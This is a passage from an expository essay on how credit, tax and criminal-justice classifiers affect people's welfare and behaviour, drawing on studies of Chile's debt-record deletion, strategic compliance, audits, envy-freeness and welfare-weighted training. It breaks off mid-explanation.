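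To separate gains from losses, Liberman and colleagues predicted everyone's risk of default twice, once with the deleted records and once without. Some people looked safer without the records, some looked riskier, and for some the prediction hardly changed. This last group was the benchmark. The researchers measured how the other two groups' borrowing differed from the benchmark's after the deletion, then compared those differences with the ones in earlier six-month periods, when the groups' borrowing had moved in parallel.

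| | People who looked safer | People who looked riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Change in predicted default | −29% | +22% |
| Change in borrowing | +11.7% | −6.4% |
| Average new borrowing without the deletion | 141,000 pesos | 215,000 pesos |
| Change per person | about +16,500 pesos ($33) | about −13,800 pesos ($28) |

The baseline amounts come from a 2018 draft by Liberman and colleagues, and the last row follows from them. The average winner gained slightly more credit than the average loser lost. Total borrowing still fell by 3.5%, or about $40 million over six months, because there were many more losers than winners, over three to one by these figures.

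People with no defaults who otherwise resembled defaulters lost the most. They tended to be poorer, to borrow small amounts and not to own a home. Their clean records had been the main thing that set them apart, and the law removed that distinction. Borrowing fell by 4.2% among lower-income borrowers as a whole. Zimmerman, one of the researchers, told Chicago Booth Review, in *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable*, that "policies that restrict information hurt the kinds of people you intend to help", and added that this often happens. In Chile, the people whose defaults were deleted did gain on the whole, but similar people with clean records lost as a result.

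Liberman and colleagues find the same pattern when they simulate a ban on using gender to predict default. The ban would raise predicted risk disproportionately for women.

Liberman and colleagues also estimate that the deletion increased the surplus lost to adverse selection by 66%. People with defaults went from getting too little credit to getting slightly too much, which was an improvement. People without defaults had already been getting too little and now got even less. The 66% estimate is less certain than the one for the fall in borrowing, because they could not see the interest rates on individual loans and had to assume how banks set prices. The loss persisted under a wide range of assumptions. But the estimate leaves out the value of deletion as insurance for people who might default one day, which could be large.

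The Chilean and American results are compatible, although the Chilean one looks much worse. The American flags were at least seven years old, and removing them changed interest rates by about a quarter of a percentage point. The Chilean defaults were still on the books, and after their deletion the median rate on small loans rose 5.3 percentage points from 26%. Rates on large loans didn't rise, so a general increase in interest rates is an unlikely explanation. Because waste grows with the square of the price change, a deletion that changes prices this much can waste far more per dollar transferred.

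### What a loan is worth to the borrower

These studies show whose predicted risk fell, who would get a loan, and at what price. None measures a borrower's error payoffs, meaning how much a mistaken refusal hurts someone who would have repaid (λ) and whether a mistaken loan helps or hurts someone who defaults (γ).

The surplus in Jansen and colleagues' study comes closest to measuring what borrowers gained or lost, because it uses their own choices to infer what a loan is worth to them. But a borrower's willingness to pay averages the loan's value across repaying and defaulting, before she knows which will happen, and it is too high if she overestimates her chance of repaying.

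Measuring λ and γ directly is hard because nobody sees both outcomes for the same person. A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid, and a borrower who defaults can't find out how she would have managed without the loan. The harm from a refusal may also take years to appear. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) points out that research on fairness in credit scoring concentrates on the initial decision and leaves open whether rejected applicants get a fair chance of approval later.

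Researchers can fill the gap with assumptions. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) simulates 500,000 loan applicants with realistic credit scores and repayment rates. As in Liu and colleagues' simulation, repayment and default each change a borrower's score by a set amount. The newer simulation also allows a refusal to change an applicant's score, but researchers still have to choose the amounts.

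The apparent gains would reverse if defaults did enough harm. In every 10,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers, 390 would get a mortgage only under the random forest. If 10% of those 390 eventually defaulted, the group would still be better off on average unless a default hurt more than nine times as much as a repaid mortgage helped. If 30% of the Chileans who gained credit from the deletion defaulted, the break-even ratio for them would be only 2.3. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, a default lowers a credit score by twice as many points as a repaid loan raises it. At that ratio both groups gain on average, though the Chileans gain only slightly. But the ratio covers only changes in credit scores, and losing a house harms a family much more than a lower score does.

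## What changes when people adapt to the classifier

So far, each person's true class has been fixed, and the classifier has affected only the decision about them. But taxpayers can choose whether to report honestly, and the tax office's rules affect that choice. A new rule can change how many people are honest as well as how many errors the office makes. A decision-maker that cares only about accuracy may be able to increase it by discouraging honesty.

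### Choosing the true class

In *Classification in Equilibrium*, Penn and Patty (2025) study a decision-maker that announces its rule in advance. Each person then decides whether to comply, which costs her c. The decision-maker sees an imperfect signal of what she did and makes its decision. A favourable decision is worth r to her whether or not she complied.

Compliance is the positive class here, so the true positive rate (one minus the false negative rate) is the share of compliers who get the favourable decision. A person who complies can expect r × true positive rate − c. A person who doesn't can expect r × false positive rate. She complies if the first amount is at least as large as the second:

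r × (true positive rate − false positive rate) ≥ c

Either way, she ends up with the better of her two options:

**payoff = the larger of (r × true positive rate − c) and (r × false positive rate)**

Accuracy does not appear in this formula. A person gains when either rate rises because, like the college applicant, she wants the favourable decision whether or not she complies. But if the number of compliers stays the same, a higher false positive rate makes the classifier less accurate.

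Suppose a tax office charges a $1,000 penalty on returns it rejects, so r is $1,000. It accepts 90% of honest returns and 40% of dishonest ones. Then it improves its checks and accepts only 10% of dishonest returns. The table shows three taxpayers who would each owe a different amount of extra tax if they filed honestly. Payoffs are measured relative to being dishonest and paying the penalty, which is set to zero.

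| Cost of honesty | Payoff with old checks | Payoff with new checks |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $600 (honest) | $600 (honest) |
| $700 | $400 (dishonest) | $200 (honest) |
| $900 | $400 (dishonest) | $100 (dishonest) |

If each kind makes up a third of taxpayers, accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, but no taxpayer gains and two of the three kinds lose. The second taxpayer limits her loss to $200 by becoming honest. If she had kept cheating, she would have lost $300.

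### Why an accurate rule may reward the wrong people

People are hardest to classify accurately when half of them comply, because the decision-maker then has only the signal to go on. If almost everybody or almost nobody complies, it can guess well without a signal. A decision-maker that wants accuracy therefore has a reason to push the compliance rate towards either extreme, and the lower one is sometimes easier to reach.

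In Penn and Patty's example, the favourable decision is a reward worth 4. The cost of complying averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so 16% of people would prefer to comply even without the reward. Signals average 1 for compliers and 0 for everyone else, with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares five rules. Penn and Patty report the second and fourth, and the others follow from the same assumptions.

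| Who gets the reward | Share who comply | Accuracy | Share rewarded | Payoff for a person with average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 16% | 16% | 100% | 4.0 |
| Signals above −0.26 | 91% | 85% | 87% | 3.1 |
| Signals above 0.5 | 98% | 69% | 68% | 2.3 |
| Signals below −1.55 | 7% | 87% | 6% | 0.2 |
| No one | 16% | 84% | 0% | 0 |

The most accurate rule rewards only the people with the worst signals. Complying lowers a person's chance of a reward, so more than half of those who would have complied anyway stop complying. The decision-maker wrongly rewards 6% of the population and wrongly refuses 7%, an error rate of 13%. If it refused everyone, it would be wrong about the 16% who comply. Compared with the best rule that rewards good signals, the most accurate rule is two percentage points more accurate, but every person loses at least 2.1, more than half the value of the reward.

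In a second example, from *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (Penn, 2025), rewarding the worst signals raises accuracy from 79% to 80% and cuts compliance from 81% to 13%.

These rules work only if the decision-maker can commit to them. Once people have acted, those with the worst signals are the least likely to have complied, so a decision-maker that wants accuracy would prefer to refuse them too. If people expect it to abandon the rule, the rule no longer discourages compliance. The decision-maker also has to know how much compliance costs people. Penn and Patty's examples show that accuracy is an unsafe goal in principle, but not that any real agency rewards bad signals.

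A milder conflict between accuracy and compliance is much more common. *Accuracy Is (Generically) Bad For Compliance* (2025) shows that the most accurate rule is almost never the one that best encourages people to comply. Compliance is highest when the gap between the true and false positive rates is as large as possible, which in the example means a cutoff of 0.5 however many people comply. The most accurate cutoff, however, depends on how many people comply. When most do, refusing anyone is usually a mistake, so a decision-maker that wants accuracy lowers its cutoff to −0.26, and compliance drops from 98% to 91%.

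Changing the decision-maker's goal can remove the worst of these incentives. A decision-maker that wants accuracy counts refusing a non-complier as a success and refusing a complier as a failure, so among the people it refuses, it prefers non-compliers. Penn and Patty prove that a decision-maker never gains from discouraging compliance if, for each decision, it likes compliers at least as much as non-compliers, and if it doesn't prefer the wrong decision for both groups. One goal that meets these conditions is to reward people only when they are, say, at least 80% likely to have complied.

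### Why it may decide at random

Penn and Patty, in *Classification algorithms and social outcomes* (2025), find that a decision-maker may also add randomness to improve accuracy. The reason is easiest to see with a test that has only two results.

Suppose a tax office's test is right about 80% of people, and the penalty is $100. Out of 100 taxpayers, 50 are honest whatever happens, and honesty costs the other 50 $25 each. If the office penalises everyone who fails, honesty raises a person's chance of avoiding the penalty from 20% to 80%, which is worth $60. This is more than the $25 cost, so all 100 are honest, and the office wrongly penalises 20 of them.

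That incentive is stronger than it needs to be. If the office penalises a random half of those who fail, it accepts 90% of honest people and would accept 60% of dishonest ones. Honesty is then worth $30, which is still enough to keep everyone honest, and the office wrongly penalises only 10 people. If it penalised nobody, 50 people would start cheating and accuracy would fall to 50%.

Here the randomness makes taxpayers better off too. The office doesn't need it if the test gives a detailed score, because it can lower its cutoff slightly instead. Penn and Patty prove in *Classification in Equilibrium* that when people can only comply or not, a single cutoff is always enough, though the best rule may reward scores below the cutoff rather than above it.

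### Wider gaps and keener punishment

According to Penn and Patty, a decision-maker that maximises accuracy can push one group towards compliance and another away from it, even when its data are highly accurate.

Adding a second group to the example with the reward of 4 shows how. Its signals are just as informative, but its average cost of complying is 0 instead of 0.5, so half its members would comply without a reward. The most accurate rule for this group rewards signals above about −0.6, which raises compliance to 96% and rewards 94% of the group. The rule for the original group still rewards the worst signals, which lowers compliance from 16% to 7%. The gap in compliance grows from 34 percentage points to 89, although the decision-maker has the same goal for both groups. Compliance moves in opposite directions only because each group has its own rule. Since the signals are equally informative,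 a single rule would raise compliance in both groups or lower it in both.

The same article reports that everyone being classified may be better off if the decision-maker is more eager to punish. A decision-maker who wants to punish more people may need more people to break the rules, and can tempt them to do so by being lenient.

Suppose 88 of 100 taxpayers are always honest, and honesty costs each of the other 12 just under $65. The penalty is $100. A check comes back clean for 95% of honest people, unclear for 4% and suspicious for 1%. For dishonest people, it comes back clean for 30%, unclear for 10% and suspicious for 60%.

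| | Office accepts only clean results | Office also accepts unclear results |
|---|---|---|
| Honest taxpayers | 100 | 88 |
| Correct decisions | 95 | 94.3 |
| Penalties | 5 | 8.1 |
| Payoff for the always honest, before any cost of honesty | $95 | $99 |
| Payoff for the other 12 | $30 | $40 |

An office that wants only accuracy chooses the strict rule. If it also values each penalty at 0.3 of a correct decision, it prefers the lenient rule (96.7 against 96.5). All 100 taxpayers gain, including the 12 who start cheating. But the public loses the tax that those 12 stop paying, which the taxpayers' payoffs don't include. An office that valued penalties very highly would penalise everyone, so the result holds only if the office values them moderately.

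### Faking and audits

People can also fake compliance, which improves their signal without changing their true class. In one example from Penn and Patty's *Classification in Equilibrium*, 65% of people comply and 35% cheat under the best single cutoff. A rule that refuses only a middle band of scores cuts cheating to 21%. Because this rule rewards some very low scores, some people who would have cheated no longer find it worthwhile. They become easier to recognise as non-compliers, and accuracy rises from 61% to 62%.

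A more familiar response to faking is to audit people. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models audits that catch fakers but sometimes wrongly flag honest applicants. Suppose 60 of 100 loan applicants are qualified, and the other 40 can get a loan only with fake documents. A loan is worth 10, faking costs 4, and anyone the lender flags loses the loan and pays a penalty of 30. An audit always exposes a fake, but it also flags 30% of honest applicants.

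| Audit rate | What unqualified applicants do | Qualified applicants flagged | Accuracy | Payoff for a qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Fake | 0% | 60% | 10 |
| 10% | Fake | 3% | 62% | 8.8 |
| 15% | Give up | 4.5% | 97% | 8.2 |
| 50% | Give up | 15% | 91% | 4 |
| 90% | Give up | None apply | 40% | 0 |

Accuracy peaks at an audit rate of 15%, the lowest rate that stops the faking. Above that rate, there are no fakers left to deter, so the lender's additional audits are all of honest applicants. Above about 83%, qualified people stop applying because they are too likely to be flagged. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that accuracy peaks at the lowest rate that deters faking whenever stopping the fakers raises accuracy more than the wrongful flags lower it.

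They find that welfare peaks at the same rate, but they measure welfare by counting correct decisions and subtracting the harm of false accusations. The applicants' own payoffs don't peak there. In the example, both qualified and unqualified applicants do best with no audits. This is partly because the model leaves out any harm fakers do to honest applicants. If defaults by fakers raised everyone's interest rate, honest applicants might want some auditing.

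The lender can get the same deterrence from frequent audits with mild penalties or from rare audits with harsh ones. Deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught multiplied by the loss, so auditing 15% of applicants with a loss of 40 deters faking exactly as well as auditing 60% with a loss of 10. An honest applicant's expected loss is 1.8 either way. The lender prefers rare audits with harsh penalties because it pays for fewer audits and turns away fewer qualified people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that doubling a penalty more than doubles the harm to someone falsely accused, and they show that a planner may then prefer milder penalties and more audits.

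Audits can also push people to become qualified instead of faking. In another of their examples, acceptance is worth 1, and an applicant can either fake a statement of her assets for 0.2 or earn a credential for 0.6. If the lender flags her, she ends up with −1. She fakes the statement when the lender checks 5% of these statements and earns the credential when the lender checks 40%. Her payoff falls from 0.7 to 0.4, although she is now qualified.

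These results come from theory and simulations, not records of real audits. When Ebrahimi and Franceschetti simulated a more varied population, welfare still peaked at an intermediate audit rate. The firm preferred a higher rate because it didn't bear the harm of its false accusations.

### When nobody would rather belong to the other group

A classifier is *envy-free* if nobody, knowing her own cost of complying, would rather have the decision-maker treat her as a member of the other group. In a 2023 paper, Patty and Penn prove that this condition is equivalent to equal error rates, the measure ProPublica used to criticize COMPAS. The theorem requires only two possible decisions and preferences that don't depend on a person's group.

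The payoff formula shows why. If both groups face the same true and false positive rates, a person with a given cost has the same payoff in either. If the true positive rate is higher in one group, someone in the other whose cost is low enough that she would comply in both will want to switch. If the false positive rate is higher in one group, someone in the other whose cost is so high that she would never comply will want to switch. The proof therefore requires each group to contain people with very low costs and people with very high ones.

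By this standard, COMPAS was unfair to Black defendants if we treat its scores as decisions. Black defendants had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate than white defendants, so a Black defendant would have been better off with white defendants' error rates whether or not he would be arrested again.

Envy-freeness compares groups only with each other, so a rule that refuses everybody also satisfies it. But it can reveal discrimination that measuring accuracy would miss. Patty and Penn describe a rule that never rewards members of one group and follows an imperfect signal for the other. If members of the first group would comply only for a reward, none of them comply, and the rule classifies them all correctly. Suppose the signal is right 80% of the time and the reward is worth 1. The rule is then 100% accurate for the first group, whose members get nothing, and 80%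 accurate for the second, whose members can all expect at least 0.2. The unfair treatment causes the behaviour that makes it look accurate, an idea that Patty and Penn trace to the economist Kenneth Arrow.

The theorem fails if there are more than two decisions. To adapt one of the paper's counterexamples, suppose students prepare for medicine, law or history, and a university places them using a test that is right 80% of the time. Every student wants only to prepare for medicine and get into it. The university follows the test for one group but swaps the test's law and history results for the other. Students in both groups have an 80% chance of getting into medicine if they prepare for it, so nobody envies the other group. But a student who prepares for law has an 80% chance of a law place in the first group and only 10% in the second.

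It also fails if the groups want different things. Suppose a school offers music and sport. Everyone in one group wants to practise music and get a music place, and everyone in the other wants the same for sport. The school ignores how pupils spend their time and gives everyone in the first group a music place and everyone in the second a sport place. Everyone gets what they want, and nobody envies anyone. But the error rate for pupils who practised sport would be 100% in the first group and 0% in the second.

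### Different consequences for the same decision

Even when two groups have equal error rates, a favourable decision can be stronger evidence of compliance in one group than in the other. Suppose the true positive rate is 75% and the false positive rate 25% for both groups, and the reward is worth 2, so people comply if their cost is at most 1. Costs average 0 in the first group and 1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Then 84% of the first group comply, but only 50% of the second. Among people who get the favourable decision, 94% of those in the first group have complied, compared with 75% of those in the second.

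In the COMPAS dispute, differing base rates made it impossible to equalise error rates and the meaning of decisions at the same time. But here the base rates depend on the reward. Penn and Patty (2026) prove that a decision-maker can always equalise both by first equalising error rates, adding randomness if necessary, and then adjusting how much the decision matters to each group. In the example, raising the second group's reward to 4 increases its compliance to 84%, and a favourable decision then means the same thing in both groups.

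If one group's costs are higher throughout, as they are here, an informative classifier can achieve both kinds of equality only if the groups face different consequences. If neither group's costs are higher throughout, some reward or penalty will work when applied equally to both. Suppose the first group's costs have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. A reward of 4 for both groups then raises compliance to 84% in each, from 50% in the first and 16% in the second. But if the second group's average cost is also changed to −1, equal consequences work only if the decision-maker penalises compliance, which lowers it to 16% in both groups.

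Envy can return when the consequences of a decision differ between groups. With rewards of 2 in the first group and 4 in the second, someone who complies at no cost expects 1.5 in the first and 3 in the second, so the first group has reason to envy the second. The decision-maker could create the same incentives by instead fining people it refuses 2 in the first group and 4 in the second. The same person would then expect to lose 0.5 in the first group and 1 in the second, so the second group would have reason to envy the first. The theorem about envy no longer applies, because the value of a decision now depends on a person's group.

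Penn and Patty point out that means-tested benefits and fines scaled to income already attach different consequences to the same decision. They don't recommend a particular scheme. Their method works only for behaviour people can still change, so it can't equalise past criminal records or medical diagnoses.

*Algorithms, Incentives, and Democracy* (Penn and Patty, 2023) also shows that if the stakes are high enough, a decision-maker can put almost everyone in whichever of the four outcomes it chooses, including the one where people comply and are refused anyway. Suppose it rewards a random 1% of those who pass a test that is right 80% of the time. Complying raises a person's chance of a reward by 0.6 percentage points, from 0.2% to 0.8%, which is worth $6,000 if the reward is worth $1 million. Anyone who can comply for less than that will do so, and the decision-maker will refuse 99.2% of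 them.

Letting people vote on the stakes can remove much of this power. In the same paper, people who are refused pay fines that fund the rewards, and everyone votes on how large both should be. Every classifier that uses the signal then leads to the same level of compliance, the one the median voter prefers, because voters can adjust the stakes to offset whatever the decision-maker does. If a city tried to raise revenue with a ticketing rule that encouraged violations, voters who valued compliance could cut the fines to zero. But voting can leave everyone with a rule that has no effect when a useful one was possible, and Penn and Patty conclude that in such cases it may be better not to let the public set the stakes.

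## Evaluating classifiers by people's welfare

Accuracy gives each correct decision one point and each mistake none, then averages the points. A welfare score instead averages the benefit each person gets from the outcome. Someone has to choose how much benefit to assign to each outcome, and that choice can change which classifier scores best.

### Benefits for the four outcomes

*A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) assigns a benefit of 2 to anyone who gets a favourable decision they don't deserve, 1 to anyone whose decision is correct, and 0 to anyone wrongly refused. Here, someone deserves a loan if they would repay it. The table applies this set of benefits and three others to two of the lender's rules from the earlier example.

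| Score | Deserved loan | Deserved refusal | Undeserved loan | Undeserved refusal | Income rule | Bank-records rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Acceptance rate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Speicher and colleagues' benefit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Applicant with good credit | 5 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 3.54 | 3.80 |

The bank-records rule is more accurate, and it is better for the applicant whose good credit a default would ruin. The income rule has a higher acceptance rate and a higher average benefit, as Speicher and colleagues define it. These two scores always rank rules the same way for a given group of people, because the average benefit equals one plus the acceptance rate minus the base rate, and the group's base rate is fixed.

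The average benefit is therefore the same for classifiers that accept the same number of people. In Speicher and colleagues' main example, five of ten people deserve the favourable decision, and two classifiers each give it to five people.

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions (benefit 1) | 6 | 4 |
| Undeserved favourable decisions (benefit 2) | 2 | 3 |
| Undeserved refusals (benefit 0) | 2 | 3 |
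| Accuracy | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average benefit | 1 | 1 |
| Inequality | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The last row is an index that economists use to measure inequality of income:

inequality = ½ × average of [(benefit / average benefit)² − 1]

Under the first classifier, the six people with a benefit of 1 add nothing to the sum, the two with a benefit of 2 add 3 each, and the two with a benefit of 0 add −1 each. The total is 4, the average is 0.4, and the index is 0.2. For the second classifier, the total is 6 and the index is 0.3. By this measure, the second classifier is less fair.

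In this example the index adds nothing to accuracy, because when a classifier makes equally many errors of both kinds, the index is half the error rate. But when the errors are unbalanced, the two measures can rank classifiers very differently. Suppose 100 loan applicants look identical and only 10 of them would repay. Refusing everyone is 90% accurate, with a benefit of 1 for 90 people and 0 for the other 10. Lending to everyone is 10% accurate, with a benefit of 2 for 90 people and 1 for the other 10. The index is 0.056 for refusing everyone and only 0.012 for lending to everyone, because it measures gaps relative to the average benefit, which is much higher when everyone gets a loan. Speicher and colleagues use the same kind of case to prove that the fairest classifier by their index can be far less accurate than the most accurate one.

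The index is more useful for comparing groups, because it equals the inequality between groups plus the inequality within them. The people in the ten-person example belong to three groups, whose average benefits are 1, 1.25 and 0.75 under the first classifier and 1 each under the second. A regulator who looked only at group averages would choose the second classifier, even though it is less accurate and produces more inequality overall.

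Speicher and colleagues found a similar problem in the COMPAS data. When they grouped defendants by race and gender, the inequality between groups never rose much above 0.01, while overall inequality reached about 0.6 at some cutoffs. They then trained classifiers to equalise the rates at which white and non-white defendants were wrongly rated high risk. This reduced inequality between the groups but raised it among white defendants, and at some settings it raised overall inequality too.

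### Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance

An inequality index also doesn't measure how much people get. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) compares a model that gives each of five people a benefit of 0.8 with one that gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The benefits are equal under the first model, but under the second, four people are better off and the fifth loses only 0.02.

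Their alternative borrows an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. Someone behind a "veil of ignorance" has to choose a rule knowing that she will be one of the people it affects, but not which one. If she dislikes risk, she will worry about ending up with a low benefit, so Heidari and colleagues measure welfare like this:

welfare = average of (benefit^α), where α is between 0 and 1

The closer α is to 0, the more she dislikes risk. With α = 0.5, which means taking square roots as in the insurance example, the equal model scores 0.89 and the unequal one 1.00, so she would choose the unequal one. The formula also gives different scores to the two classifiers in the ten-person example, 0.88 and 0.82. When two models have the same average benefit, as those classifiers do, welfare always ranks them in the same order as a standard inequality index.

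For a decision with only two options, this is the earlier formula with different payoffs. Taking square roots leaves benefits of 0 and 1 unchanged and lowers a benefit of 2 to 1.41. An undeserved refusal still reduces welfare by 1 (λ = −1), but an undeserved favourable decision now adds 0.41 instead of 1 (γ = 0.41). The choice of α therefore determines how much an undeserved favourable decision adds to welfare.

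Heidari and colleagues assume that an error in someone's favour always benefits them, so their measure of welfare is highest when everyone gets the favourable decision. They therefore train a classifier to be as accurate as possible while keeping welfare above a minimum, τ, rather than maximising welfare.

Suppose a regulator uses the benefits from the COMPAS experiment, which are 0 for an undeserved refusal, 1 for a correct decision and 1.5 for an undeserved favourable decision. With α = 0.5, the income rule scores 1.007 and the bank-records rule 1.001. If the regulator sets the minimum score at 1.005, the lender has to use the income rule, which is eight percentage points less accurate. Accuracy also fell in the experiments as the minimum rose, and it fell further when α was low.

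The classifiers met a higher minimum largely by giving everyone a better score. In the COMPAS data, being male counted against a defendant at first, but counted in his favour once the minimum was high enough. The gaps between racial groups' error rates also shrank, and they disappeared once everyone got the favourable decision. This helps a defendant who wants to be released, but a borrower who would be ruined by a default is worse off when the regulator's minimum forces the lender to adopt such a rule.

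So far, everybody's benefit has had the same weight. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, work out what weights a planner would have to put on different people's welfare to make the same decisions as a given classifier. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to what she gains from the favourable decision. Suppose a loan is worth 4 to one applicant and 1 to another, and a lender treats them as equally good candidates for its last loan. Whether or not it means to, the lender is then valuing each unit of the second applicant's welfare four times as highly as the first's.

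### Fairness rules that leave people worse off

A regulator rarely knows what a loan is worth to each borrower, so it has to make an assumption. Ben-Porat and colleagues show that if the assumption is wrong, a fairness rule can hurt the group it was supposed to help.

The example has two groups of 84 people each. In the first group, 56 people have a 75% chance of repaying a loan and 28 have a 25% chance. In the second, 28 are certain to repay and 56 are certain to default. The bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default, so it lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above two-thirds.

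Suppose everyone values a loan equally, whether or not they would repay it. The second group is then worse off, because the bank lends to only a third of its members but to two-thirds of the first group. But the regulator assumes that only people who would repay a loan benefit from it, and it requires equal opportunity, which means the bank must lend to the same share of those people in each group.

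| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who would repay | 49 | 28 |
| Of those, people who get a loan without the rule | 42 (86%) | 28 (100%) |
| Of those, people who get a loan with the rule | 42 (86%) | 24 (86%) |
| All loans without the rule | 56 | 28 |
| All loans with the rule | 56 | 24 |

The second group was doing better by the regulator's measure. The bank could equalise the shares by lending to everyone in the first group, but the 28 extra loans would cost it 35 on average. It instead refuses four people in the second group who were certain to repay, which costs it only 4 and lowers the share of that group with a loan from 33% to 29%.

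The regulator doesn't need to know people's payoffs exactly to avoid this. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that a rule equalising the groups' assumed welfare never hurts the disadvantaged group if the regulator is right about which group that is. But the rule may not help that group either. If the regulator in the example had required equal acceptance rates, it would have correctly treated the second group as worse off. The bank would then have refused 28 people in the first group rather than lend to 28 more in the second. The refusals would have cost it 7 on average, while the extra loans would all have gone to people certain to default and cost it 56. The second group would still have had 28 loans. The proof relies on the assumption that no one's expected benefit from a loan is negative. When loans do harm, as in Liu and colleagues' simulations, lending more to a group can still hurt it.

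Hu and Chen found that a fairness rule can leave both groups worse off. Suppose a lender wants to use the most accurate of three lending rules (the numbers are invented).

| Rule | Accuracy | First group accepted | Second group accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| B | 87% | 65% | 55% | 10 points |
| C | 84% | 85% | 78% | 7 points |

Without a fairness requirement, the lender picks A. If a regulator limits the gap to 10 points, the lender switches to B, the more accurate of the two rules that qualify. Both groups now get fewer loans, and the lender makes more mistakes. Rule C would also have met the limit and given both groups more loans, but neither the lender's goal nor the regulator's limit favours it.

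Hu and Chen study the support vector machine, a standard method that separates two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in higher dimensions. They prove that whenever a limit on unfairness affects the classifier, some tighter limit makes neither group better off, and that in some cases a tighter limit makes both worse off. They also demonstrate the effect on a standard dataset for predicting income. The proof doesn't show how often a regulator would choose such a limit. Hu and Chen also measure a group's welfare by its acceptance rate, so every lost loan counts as a harm.

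The two results differ partly because Ben-Porat and colleagues' bank can use a separate rule for each group. It can then lend more to the disadvantaged group without changing its decisions about the other. Hu and Chen's classifier applies one rule to everyone, so changing it to narrow a gap between the groups can leave both with fewer loans. Ben-Porat and colleagues note that both groups can also lose in their model if the bank isn't allowed to consider group membership. They also cite evidence from the United States that "ban the box" policies, which hide applicants' criminal records from employers, reduced minorities' chances of getting a job.

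### Asking people what a correct decision is worth

Asking people for their payoffs, instead of guessing, gives them a reason to exaggerate, according to Sadi and colleagues, who showed that the most accurate classifier can be very bad for total welfare. If a clinic promised to work hardest on the patients who cared most about a correct diagnosis, every patient would claim to care as much as the clinic's form allowed. The clinic would then give them all the same weight and end up with the most accurate classifier again.

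Their solution is to hold an auction for correct predictions. Suppose a clinic has three patients, Anna, Ben and Carla, and two classifiers. One classifier diagnoses only Anna correctly, and the other diagnoses only Ben and Carla correctly. A correct diagnosis is worth 10 to Anna, 3 to Ben and 4 to Carla. If each patient bids what a correct diagnosis is worth to them, the clinic uses the classifier that is right about Anna, because 10 is more than 3 + 4.

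Anna then pays 7, the lowest bid that would have won, so her best strategy is to bid what the diagnosis is worth to her. If she bid 100, she would still win and pay 7. If she bid 6, she would lose a diagnosis worth 10 that she could have had for 7. And if it were worth only 5 to her, bidding 8 would win it at a price of 7, leaving her 2 worse off.

For this to work with a real learning algorithm, raising a person's bid must never turn a correct prediction about them into a wrong one. Sadi and colleagues prove that this holds for a broad class of algorithms that use bids as weights in training. A theorem by the economist Roger Myerson then guarantees that people do best by bidding honestly if each winner is charged the lowest bid with which they would still have won.

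Only the people whose data train the classifier take part in the auction, and everyone it later classifies benefits without paying. The main theorem is that, for common linear methods such as support vector machines and logistic regression, the expected total payment stays below a fixed limit however many people take part.

You pay only if your bid changes the prediction about you from wrong to right. In a large dataset, one person's bid barely moves the line between the two classes, so it can matter only if you are very close to that line. Doubling the number of people halves the width of the strip where a bid can matter but doubles the number of people per unit of width, so about as many people pay as before. But if a method classifies each person by looking at a few similar people, one bid can outweigh those neighbours no matter how large the dataset is. Total payments then grow at least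 in proportion to the number of people if the data are noisy.

Sadi and colleagues tested the auction on American census data, with a classifier that predicts people's income. They had to invent the values people place on a correct prediction. When they based the values on weekly working hours, training for welfare instead of accuracy raised welfare by up to 5% and lowered accuracy only slightly. When they gave one class much higher values than the other, welfare rose by as much as 23% and accuracy fell by as much as 21%. At most 20 people had to pay. The experiments show that the auction works as designed, but because the values were invented, they don't show how much real people's values differ.

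An auction also favours people with money. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that some people can't afford to bid what a correct prediction is worth to them and that a few people pay for a classifier that benefits everybody. They suggest that the system's operator could cover the payments.

A more basic limitation is that each person reports only one number, how much more a correct prediction is worth to them than a wrong one, and that number must be positive. This works for a patient who wants to know what is wrong with her, but not for the loan applicant with poor credit. She gains 5 from a correct decision if she would repay, but loses 2 from a correct decision if she would default.

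Suppose all 100 of the lender's applicants are like her, and none of them knows whether she would repay. With an 80% chance of repaying, a correct decision is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 to each of them on average. They all truthfully bid 3.6, so they all get the same weight, and the auction selects the more accurate bank-records rule. But each applicant would have been better off under the income rule, which is worth 0.14 to her, compared with 0.05 for the bank-records rule.

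A correct decision means a loan for some people and a refusal for others, and one number can't represent both. The lender would have to ask for λ and γ separately, but the payment rule is designed for one number per person. Negative bids wouldn't be a simple solution either, because they would reward the classifier for being wrong about some people, and the usual training methods work reliably only when no weight is negative.

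This counts against using the auction to measure welfare in lending, but not against welfare as a goal. Rosenfeld, who also worked on the auction paper, had already made the general case for that goal with Xu in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025). They argue that a classifier used on people distributes something scarce, so its designers should ask, as economists do, who benefits and how people will respond. This argument applies equally to an applicant who hopes for a mistake in her favor, as long as the designers measure what she gains from it.

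### Adding the payoffs after training

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found, in *Misaligned by Design*, that training a classifier with the known payoffs, which is the obvious way to use them, can produce a worse classifier even when it is judged by those payoffs. For example, if missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, this kind of training makes each missed case count 99 times as much.

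They compared two methods. The first used the 99-to-1 weights during training. The second trained a model to predict ordinary probabilities and applied the weights afterwards. For two classes, the adjustment is:

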